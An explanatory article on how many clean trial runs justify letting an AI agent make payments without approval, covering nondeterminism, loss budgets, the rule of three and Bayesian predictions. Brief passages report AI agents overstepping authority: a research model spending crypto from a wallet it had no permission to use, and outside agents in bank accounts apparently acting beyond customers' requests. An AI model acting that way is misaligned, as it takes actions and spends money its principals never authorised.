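# Statistical acceptance testing for AI agents that can move money

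## What is being tested when an AI agent asks for access to money?

Statistical acceptance testing means deciding whether to accept something by examining a sample of it. Factories have long used it on shipments of parts. An inspector measures some of the parts, counts the defective ones, and accepts or rejects the whole shipment by a rule the factory set beforehand. An organisation can use the same reasoning to decide whether to let an AI agent make payments. The sample is a set of trial payments, and acceptance means letting the agent pay without a person approving each transaction first.

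Conventional payment software processes the same invoice the same way every time. An agent built on a language model may not, so even fifty correct payments do not guarantee that the next one will be correct. The number of trials needed depends on what counts as a trial, what counts as an incorrect payment, and which future payments the trials are meant to represent.

### The agent and its permission

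A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model plus software that connects it to tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a feedback loop that can continue for dozens or hundreds of steps. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, this loop turns a model's text into payment operations. A test of an agent therefore covers the whole system, including the model's instructions, its tools and the software around it.

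The banking tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) include one tool that looks up an account balance and another, send_money, that takes a recipient, an amount, a subject and a date. Of the two, only send_money changes the account. An agent with read access can still do harm by leaking data or misinforming someone who relies on it, but it needs write access to change the ledger, the record of what the company has paid and to whom.

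A hypothetical payables agent makes 1,000 payments a day. It reads supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and calls a payment tool. The company grants it specific permissions rather than general access to money. Each permission is authority to take one class of action, up to stated limits, without prior human approval. For instance, one permission might let the agent pay invoices that match a purchase order, to suppliers already on file, up to a fixed sum per payment and per day. Changing a supplier's bank details would need a separate permission and a separate test, because a clean history of paying invoices is little evidence of how the agent handles a request to change an account number.

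An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody approves its actions in advance. An assistant that gets 90% of its tasks right can be useful while a person reviews its work. *Key Findings*, a summary of Princeton University research on agent reliability, calls the same success rate unacceptable in automation, where nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

### Why two runs of the same case differ

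A run is one execution of the agent on one case, from input to last action. For the payables agent, a case is an invoice and the records relevant to it. The same case can produce different runs.

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, but on most services the agent's output can still vary between identical runs. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds. Other users' traffic can therefore change which of two almost equally likely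 tokens the software picks.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds on a workload that normally took 26. A company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot make this change itself.

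Tools also add variation, such as when an exchange rate moves, a colleague updates a supplier record, or a bank's service times out. Anthropic has reported anecdotally that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic.

Small differences then grow, because everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the text was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a turn of phrase. One run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task. For one of the agents, going to temperature zero moved the typical point of first difference from the 5th token to the 56th, which delayed the divergence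 but didn't prevent it. Tool calls also tend to diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that 60% of first differences between runs fell within the first two steps. A payables agent that opens the wrong one of two similar supplier records at step one may do every later step correctly and still pay the wrong supplier.

### Divergence, failure and the failure rate

A divergent run is one that differs from other runs on the same case. A run fails if it breaks a criterion fixed before the test, for example by paying the wrong payee, paying the wrong amount or making a duplicate payment. A clean run is one that does not fail. Divergence and failure can each occur without the other.

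Many differences between runs are harmless. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two small models 100 times each on a loan-loss calculation and on a contract-sorting task. Depending on the model and the task, between 42% and 91% of runs matched the most common record exactly, yet the success rate stayed between 97% and 100%. Much of the difference was in the wording of the plan the model wrote before starting work. Forcing the plan into a fixed format raised exact matches to at least 98%.

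An agent can also be wrong in the same way every time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, told a small model to escalate whenever two accounts differed by 1,000 cents or more. In one case the difference was 2,000 cents, but the model chose to investigate instead in all three runs. The paper also compares two automated gates that judge whether a proposed banking action should go ahead. One gate repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but matched the written rule in 54.5% of its answers. The other repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and matched the rule in 82.6% of its answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions and found that a model took much the same path to a wrong answer each time on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions. Repeatability helps auditors and engineers looking for a fault, but the decision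 to give an agent access to money should be based on a count of its failures.

Acceptance testing estimates the agent's failure rate, which is the probability that a run fails when cases arrive as they do in use. Chance affects both which invoice arrives and what the agent does with it. Suppose 1% of invoices are in a foreign currency, and the agent mishandles one in ten of those but never errs on the rest. Its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or about one bad payment a day if it makes 1,000 payments a day. A tester who ran the agent 10,000 times on the same domestic invoice would see no failures.

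Nobody can observe an agent's failure rate directly. A test can only provide evidence that it is below the tolerable failure rate, which is the highest rate at which the company would still grant the permission. The tolerable rate depends on what a failure costs. The confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be. In a test at 95% confidence, an agent whose failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that an agent that passed has a failure rate below the tolerable one.

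### Where to look for a failure

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an AI travel agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when the real test is whether the reservation exists in the database. τ-Banking, a benchmark introduced in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), applies the same principle to agents that serve simulated customers under the rules of a fictional financial company. An agent passes a task when the database at the end matches the correct final state (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models passed only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt.

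For the payables agent, the final ledger should show one new payment, to the right account, for the right amount in the right currency, with the right invoice reference, and nothing else. Checking that there is nothing else catches duplicate payments. The agent can correctly decide to approve an invoice and still send the money to a supplier with a similar name. A wrong reference can lead the company to pay twice, because the supplier cannot match the first payment and sends a reminder.

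The ledger does not capture everything either. If the agent tries to send $50,000 instead of $5,000 and a bank limit blocks the transfer, the ledger shows no error even though the agent has failed. The tester therefore needs the arguments of each payment call (payee, amount, currency and reference). Anthropic's guide sketches a refund test that checks both that the database shows a processed refund and that the call asked for no more than 100. *LedgerAgent* (2026) applies similar checks before a call goes through, such as whether the account ownership and the payment are consistent with the records. The tester should also check the decision the agent reports, because if the agent pays an invoice but reports it as on hold, a colleague may pay it again by hand.

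The arguments an agent passes to its tools need close checking when it moves money, because any change to an account number is an error. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, but the tasks there were things like finding contacts and scheduling meetings, where one search phrase does as well as another. Across 1,140 runs of six models, the order of tools was fairly stable (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1) and the arguments less so (0.69). Comparing final messages word for word is pointless, because fewer than 5% matched even when the tools and their order were the same. Graders also make mistakes, which affects how much a run recorded as clean can count.

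### How much financial agents vary

The most direct evidence on financial tasks comes from *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an IBM study of 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In one task the agent sorted alerts about suspicious transactions, and in the other it dealt with errors in financial data. Models on local hardware ran each case eight times, and models accessed through a provider's service ran it three times. The study counted a case as repeatable only if all its runs agreed.

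On the data errors, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases and its sequence of tools in 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that passes the problem to a human. A test of decisions alone would have missed this difference. In three of the transaction alert cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order across runs but reached different decisions.

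Both models date from 2025. The percentages are a poor basis for ranking models, since more repeats give more chances to disagree. In Khatchadourian's illustration, an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer otherwise will give the same answer on every run in 73% of cases with three runs, but in only 43% with eight. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the model's answer, so some of the recorded agreement and disagreement may come from the default rather than the model.

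Newer models show the same gap. In July 2026 the DFAH-Bench experiments tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same two kinds of task, with three runs per case, and recorded arguments and results as well as tool names. On average, 94–95% of runs matched the most common decision for their case, 67–69% matched the most common order of tools, and 45–52% matched when arguments and results also had to agree. The earlier 84% required every run of a case to agree, which is a stricter measure, so the 95% here is not a sign of progress. In one case all three runs used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision, but one searched the company's past fixes under a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. Khatchadourian does not claim that this difference did any harm, and the synthetic cases cannot show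 how often such differences would cause harm in a real finance department.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. In the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, an error that a payables agent must not make.

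### All of the runs, or at least one

Two measures of repeated success appear throughout this literature, and their names are nearly identical. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a case succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each of three independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits work where someone can discard the bad attempts, such as a programmer who runs an agent five times and keeps the patch that passes the tests. Pass^k is the relevant measure for permission to make payments, because a payment to the wrong account has already left by the time a second attempt begins.

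Both formulas assume that p is the same for every case, but real cases differ. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. If every task had the same chance of being solved, the agent would have solved a task five times out of five only 0.5% of the time, and at least once in five 88% of the time. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Similarly, a payables agent with a failure rate of one in a thousand could be slightly unreliable on every invoice, or it could be dependable on nearly all invoices and fail almost every time on one rare kind. Repeating a common invoice can reveal only the first problem.

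## Why does one bad run matter so much when the agent can move money?

Suppose the payables agent makes 1,000 payments a day, 250 days a year, and each failure costs the company an average of $2,000 that it never recovers. The expected annual loss is the number of payments per year times the failure rate times the average loss per failure. At a 1% failure rate, that is 250,000 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $5 million.

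| Failure rate | Average failures a year | Expected annual loss | Chance of at least one failure on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | $5,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 250 | $500,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 25 | $50,000 | 9.5% |

The last column is calculated assuming that failures are independent. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance that all 1,000 payments are clean is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, so there is a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. At 1,000 payments per working day, an agent that gets 99.99% of payments right makes about one bad payment every ten working days.

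Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the agent saves. If automation saves $2 per payment, or $500,000 a year, the losses from a 0.1% failure rate equal the entire savings. An ordinary failure cancels a day's savings, while losing a single $1 million payment cancels two years' worth.

### From a loss budget to a tolerable failure rate

A loss budget is the loss from agent failures that the company accepts over a stated period. Suppose the company sets it at $50,000 a year. Dividing the budget by what the agent would lose if every payment failed gives the tolerable failure rate:

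tolerable failure rate = $50,000 ÷ (250,000 × $2,000) = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Showing at 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 payments takes about 30,000 clean runs. The tolerable failure rate also depends on volume. If the company later doubles the agent's volume to 2,000 payments a day and keeps the same budget, the tolerable rate halves to 0.005%, and the old test no longer supports the permission even though the agent hasn't changed.

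The calculation treats the budget as a long-run average. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% averages 25 failures a year, but if failures are independent, it has more than 25 in about 45% of years. A finance director may instead mean $50,000 as a limit to be exceeded in at most one year in twenty. The tolerable failure rate is then about 0.007%, even if every failure costs exactly $2,000.

### How large a single failure can be

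Failures don't all cost the same. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost $1,000 and the remaining one costs $1,001,000. The average is still $2,000, and at a failure rate of 0.01% the expected annual loss is still $50,000. But in most years the company loses about $25,000, half its budget, and in about one year in forty it loses more than $1 million.

A company with this pattern of losses would probably underestimate its average loss per failure. If it reviewed 100 past failures, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was the expensive kind. In that case, it would put the average at $1,000 and set a tolerable failure rate twice as high as it should be.

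In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and let it trade and post on X. A stranger on X asked for four units of the cryptocurrency Solana, worth about $320, and the agent sent its entire holding of another token. The agent valued the gift at about a quarter of a million dollars, according to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), an article by the comparison site Finder. Pash's own account, written as pashpashpash, is titled *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at $441,000 at the time of the transfer, but the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. After the price rose, the same number of tokens was worth almost $550,000.

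The size of this loss therefore varies more than tenfold depending on the valuation method. A supplier invoice in dollars is much easier to value, but a company that lets an agent trade has to choose a method before it can set a meaningful loss budget.

The transfer is weak evidence about the effects of random sampling. In Pash's account, the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which had no record of the wallet's balance. The agent read transcripts of its earlier conversations and resumed giving small sums to people who asked. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, then checked the balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase, though almost all of them had been in the wallet for days. On this account, missing information caused the mistake and could have caused it again on many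 reruns of the same case. Chance may have contributed to the overlong tool name, but Pash did not know where the name came from.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the agent got the amount wrong by a factor of a thousand and sent about 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. The error could have come from an unlucky sample or from a unit conversion that goes wrong every time. Distinguishing the two would require repeated runs from the same starting state, and Pash describes none.

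The incident shows that a run of small successes reveals little about the size of a later failure. The agent had already made several gifts of a few hundred dollars without trouble, but the amount it could lose had grown far beyond Pash's original $50,000 because strangers had created a token in its name and sent the agent 5% of the supply.

### Money that does not come back

The cost of a failure also depends on whether the company can undo it. If the payables agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can credit the second payment against the next invoice, and the company may lose only some staff time. If the agent sends the same sum to a stranger's account, the company may lose all of it. A tester who only counts failures would record one in each case.

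The main concern in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), is this combination of variable decisions and final payments. Payment networks follow fixed rules and give a completed payment legal finality. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that banks have used AI in payments since the 1980s, when American Express automated part of its credit authorisation, but those systems assessed payments that people had started. They warn that agents could make irreversible payments "without proper controls, checks, or accountability". They propose letting the model work out what to pay while fixed rules govern authorisation and settlement. Their note is a framework for discussion and contains no measured failure rates.

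Someone also has to bear a loss that nobody can reverse. The K99.1FM article compares the terms of five US investment platforms that offer AI trading agents and finds that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US broker fails, does not cover trades that an agent makes by mistake. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for shoppers "murky". A company that runs its own payables agent should assume that it will bear the whole loss unless a contract provides otherwise.

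Banks began to confront the problem publicly in October 2026. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cited unnamed sources who said that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating inside customer accounts. Customers had generally shared their login details willingly, against most banks' rules, and some agents had tried to do things that appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked for. The sources also said that Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Nine days earlier, JPMorgan executives had said on an earnings call that the bank blocked some services that let agents move money, and that customers could be liable for unwanted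 actions by agents using their credentials.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because they count neither failures nor runs. They also give no loss figures. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's action, so it is unclear which actions count as failures. An odd transfer might come from the model's sampling, a vague instruction, an attacker, or a customer who wanted it. The reports are better evidence of how banks see the risk. Most of the banks have allowed agents read-only access or are moving towards it.

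An agent can also exceed its authority while trying to finish its task. For example, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an OpenAI research model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. The cryptocurrency was on a test network and had little real value.

### One fault at machine speed

The 9.5% daily chance of a failure assumes that failures are independent. But an agent could make every payment correctly for 9,999 working days and then get all 1,000 wrong on the next. Over those forty years, its average failure rate would still be 0.01% and its average annual loss would still be $50,000, but it would lose the whole $2 million in one day. An error in the agent's instructions could cause this, because the agent reads the same instructions in every run.

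The best-documented case of a repeated fault in finance involved conventional software. Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

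According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending trades because the share count no longer stopped it.

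Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they did not usually read messages of that type and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

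The fault at Knight was deterministic. The same order on the same server would have triggered it every time, and a tester could have sent any number of orders through the seven updated servers without seeing a failure. We therefore can't use the case to estimate how often an AI agent will fail, but it does show how much a fault can cost when software repeats it faster than people can find it. An agent with a payment tool can also repeat an action quickly.

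Knight's history also shows that past losses can be a poor guide to the worst case. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Ten months later, the firm lost about sixty times as much.

### What a clean test can say about the size of losses

A test with no failures can set an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show how much a failure costs. The tolerable rate of 0.01% therefore rests on an untested assumption that the average is $2,000. Figures for past staff mistakes may not help much either, since an agent may make different mistakes.

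Without that assumption, the only safe course is to suppose that every failure costs as much as a run possibly can:

expected annual loss ≤ payments per year × upper bound on the failure rate × largest possible loss per run.

The bound holds even if failures come in clusters, because expected losses add up whether or not the runs are independent. But clusters make it harder to find a valid upper bound on the failure rate.

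If no run can lose more than $50,000 and testing has shown that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, the bound for a year of 250,000 payments is 250,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $1.25 million, or 25 times the loss budget. To reduce the bound to $50,000 by testing alone, the company would have to show a failure rate of at most 0.0004%, or one failure in a year of payments. If the agent can instead empty a $10 million account in one run, the bound is $250 million, which is useless because it exceeds the account's balance. Capping how much the agent can spend per run lowers the bound without more testing.

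One run can lose much more than the limit on each payment. On average, each of Knight's 212 orders led to about 19,000 trades and a loss of more than $2 million. If the payables agent has a limit of $50,000 per payment but can repeat a payment ten times, it can lose $500,000 in one run. The largest possible loss can also change after the test, as it did for Lobstar Wilde when strangers added funds to its wallet.

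### People and ordinary software also make mistakes

Defenders of payment agents can reply that the company already loses money to errors. Clerks mistype amounts and pay invoices twice, and Knight's router caused its losses without any AI. It makes little sense to refuse an agent for sometimes failing if the present system fails more often.

Some evidence suggests that payment errors are common. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Trustmi, which sells payment-checking software, analysed $240 billion in business payments over one year and found errors in $1 of every $48. Duplicate invoices and duplicate payments made up about half of the affected value, and data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches each made up a fifth. Trustmi has an interest in a high figure, but the more basic problem is that the figure is a share of payment value, not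 a failure rate.

Trustmi's figure of one dollar in 48 is about 2% of the value of payments, while a failure rate is the share of payments that go wrong, whatever their size. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and is 21 times the size of each of the others, it accounts for about $1 in $48, although the failure rate is only 0.1%. If the errors are mostly in small payments, the failure rate could be well above 2%. The Trustmi figure also includes errors that its software stopped before any money left, so it can't be used to work out how many errors got through, which is what a loss budget has to cover.

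In a fair comparison, the staff and the agent would handle the same random sample of invoices under the same controls, and a grader who doesn't know which of them handled each invoice would apply the same definition of failure to both. Comparing an agent working alone with a clerk whose payments a manager approves would be misleading, as would counting an agent's blocked payments as failures while ignoring a clerk's. The comparison should also include the money lost after recoveries and the cost of the staff and the checks.

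The risk also depends on how errors spread. If 25 clerks each pay 40 invoices a day and one of them misunderstands a rule, at most 40 payments go wrong that day. If an agent handles all 1,000 invoices, the same misunderstanding could affect every one. The clerks and the agent could have the same failure rate and average loss, yet the company might need far more cash in reserve to survive the agent's worst day.

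An agent that exceeds the loss budget could still lose the company less money than its staff do. Suppose staff get 0.05% of payments wrong at an average cost of $2,000 per error, so the company now loses $250,000 a year. An agent with a failure rate of 0.02% and the same average loss would cost it $100,000 a year. That is twice the $50,000 loss budget, but rejecting the agent for that reason would leave the company losing $150,000 more each year than it would with the agent. The company should therefore measure what its current payment errors cost before it sets a loss budget.

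## How many clean runs does a permission need?

A loss budget of $50,000 a year set the payables agent's tolerable failure rate at 0.01%, or one bad payment in 10,000. The simplest way to test an agent against that rate is a zero-failure plan. The company chooses a number of runs in advance, and the agent passes only if all of them are clean.

### Deriving the number

If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of 100 clean runs (0.99^100), so 100 clean runs do little to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

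To choose n, the company sets p to the tolerable failure rate and decides how often it is willing to pass an agent that bad. At confidence C, the chance must be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For a tolerable failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the number of clean runs needed is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Agents with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass, because the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the failure rate p grows.

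| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more runs, while cutting the tolerable failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends mostly on the tolerable rate.

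For the payables agent, 29,956 runs is about six weeks of payments. Checking those runs may cost more than the model's fees. If a person needs two minutes to check each run against the ledger and the payment calls, the checking takes about 1,000 hours.

The plan can also reject good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the company's limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 runs. The company can't restart the count after a failure and keep the same 95% confidence, because every restart gives a bad agent another chance to pass.

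### The rule of three

ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the formula for 95% confidence reduces to n ≈ 3 ÷ p. Equivalently, n clean runs put an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 paper by Louis, and they retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example. A dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%,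 which is twelve times the old dye's known risk. Showing with 95% confidence that the new dye is no more dangerous than the old one would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read of operations with a complication rate of zero. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30, and it is too pessimistic for smaller ones. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 30% by the rule of three and 25.9% by the exact formula. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested dividing 3 by n + 1.7, which gives 25.6% for ten runs and is easy to calculate by hand.

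The upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, however long the record. Chang (2026) makes this point about clean runs of any kind in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. Dividing zero failures by n runs gives an estimated failure rate of zero, but an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would produce that same estimate in 61% of 100-run tests.

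### Ten clean approvals

Some rules for agents require a perfect record without saying how many runs it must cover. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, requires an agent to pass every repeated trial of every safety and authority case before release. This is a zero-failure plan, and its strength depends on the number of trials. If a company ran 50 cases five times each, the 250 clean runs could not rule out a failure rate of 1.2%, even if the runs were independent and the mix of cases matched actual use.

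Other rules use a round number. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes software that holds an agent's actions until a person approves them. The software stops asking after enough clean approvals in a row for one type of action on one resource, such as writing documentation in a particular code repository. Taneja and Weber criticise the common threshold of ten. An agent that fails 25.9% of the time has a 5% chance of ten clean approvals in a row, so ten approvals establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 25.9%. An agent that fails one time in ten would pass about 35% of the time.

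They propose that the operator state a tolerable failure rate for each class of action and work out the threshold from the zero-failure formula.

| Class of action | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading, issue administration | 10% | 29 |
| Shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction | 5% | 59 |
| Business logic, software dependencies, merges, typed input | 2% | 149 |
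| A stricter tolerance, with no class assigned to it | 0.5% | 598 |
| The 13 most severe classes, such as using credentials or deleting a repository | 0% | No number is enough |

By this table, a flat threshold of ten clean runs provides between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence needed. The grouping is a proposal, and the product still applies one threshold, ten by default, to every class that can qualify. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, the company that sells it.

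Their method suits payments, but the non-zero tolerances in their table are too loose. At the strictest of these, a failure rate of 0.5%, the payables agent would make five bad payments a day and cost the company $2.5 million a year. The agent's tolerable rate is 0.01%, which requires fifty times as many clean runs as the table's 598.

Taneja and Weber also point out a weakness in counting approvals. The clean runs in their record all happened while a person was reviewing the agent's actions, but once the agent reaches the threshold, it works without review. A tester who checks every run against fixed criteria avoids part of this problem, because the score doesn't depend on what a busy approver happened to notice.

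### What 95% confidence covers

The share of passing agents that are good enough can differ from 95%, which describes only the test, because it also depends on which agents the company tests. Suppose the company puts 100 candidate agents through the 299-run plan. Ninety have a failure rate just above the tolerable 1%, and ten have a rate of 0.01%. About four or five of the bad agents pass, along with nearly all of the good ones. Roughly a third of the agents that pass are therefore bad, even though the test worked as designed.

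The same thing happens when one agent seeks many permissions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who tests 100 permissions at 95% confidence should expect about five false acceptances and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Those figures assume that the agent's failure rate is at the limit for every permission, and a better agent would produce fewer false acceptances. A company that wants no more than a 5% chance of any false acceptance across all 100 can test each permission at 99.95% confidence. If the tolerable failure rate is 5%, this takes 149 clean runs per permission instead of 59.

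An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, suppose 299 runs test how the agent reads invoices, another 299 test how it fills in payment calls, and all are clean. Adding the two 1% bounds gives a 2% bound on the share of payments that could go wrong. But if each step failed 1% of the time, the chance of both tests being clean would be only about 0.25%. Taken together, the two tests support a 95% bound of about 1% on the combined failure rate.

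A confidence level does not account for the tester's own mistakes. *PCAOB's AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US board that oversees company auditors, separates sampling risk, which comes from examining only part of a population, from the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for other reasons. A larger sample reduces only the sampling risk. If checkers miss one bad payment in five, the payables agent needs about 37,400 runs with no recorded failure to support the claim that 29,956 would support if checkers caught every bad payment.

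### Predicting the next runs

A finance director may instead want to know how likely an agent with this clean record is to make the next 10,000 payments without a failure. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but the company must first choose a prior, which describes how likely it considered each possible failure rate before the test.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the company weights each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced the record. Multiplying by n + 1 makes the weights add up to one. The chance that the next m runs are all clean is then the weighted average of (1 − p)^m:

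∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After ten clean approvals, the next action has an 11 in 12 chance of being clean, and so about an 8.3% chance of failing. Taneja and Weber give the 8.3% figure so that readers don't mistake their 25.9% for the chance that the eleventh action fails.

After 299 clean runs, the chance of another 10,000 is 300 ÷ 10,300, or about 3%. After the full 29,956, the chance of a clean next day is 97%, and the chance of a clean next year is 11%. After n clean runs, the chance of n more is about 50%. To be 95% sure of m more clean runs, the company first needs about 19 times as many, or 190,000 for 10,000 payments.

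These predictions depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives even odds that the agent fails more than half the time, which nobody about to trust it with payments would believe. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts extra weight near 0% and near 100%. Both are supposed to express near-ignorance, and they usually lead to similar answers when the runs include both successes and failures, but to very different answers when there are no failures. A company can also base its prior on earlier evidence about the agent. The table compares four priors.

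| Prior | Chance of 10,000 more clean runs, after 299 | Chance of 10,000 more clean runs, after 29,956 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3% | 75% |
| Jeffreys | 17% | 87% |
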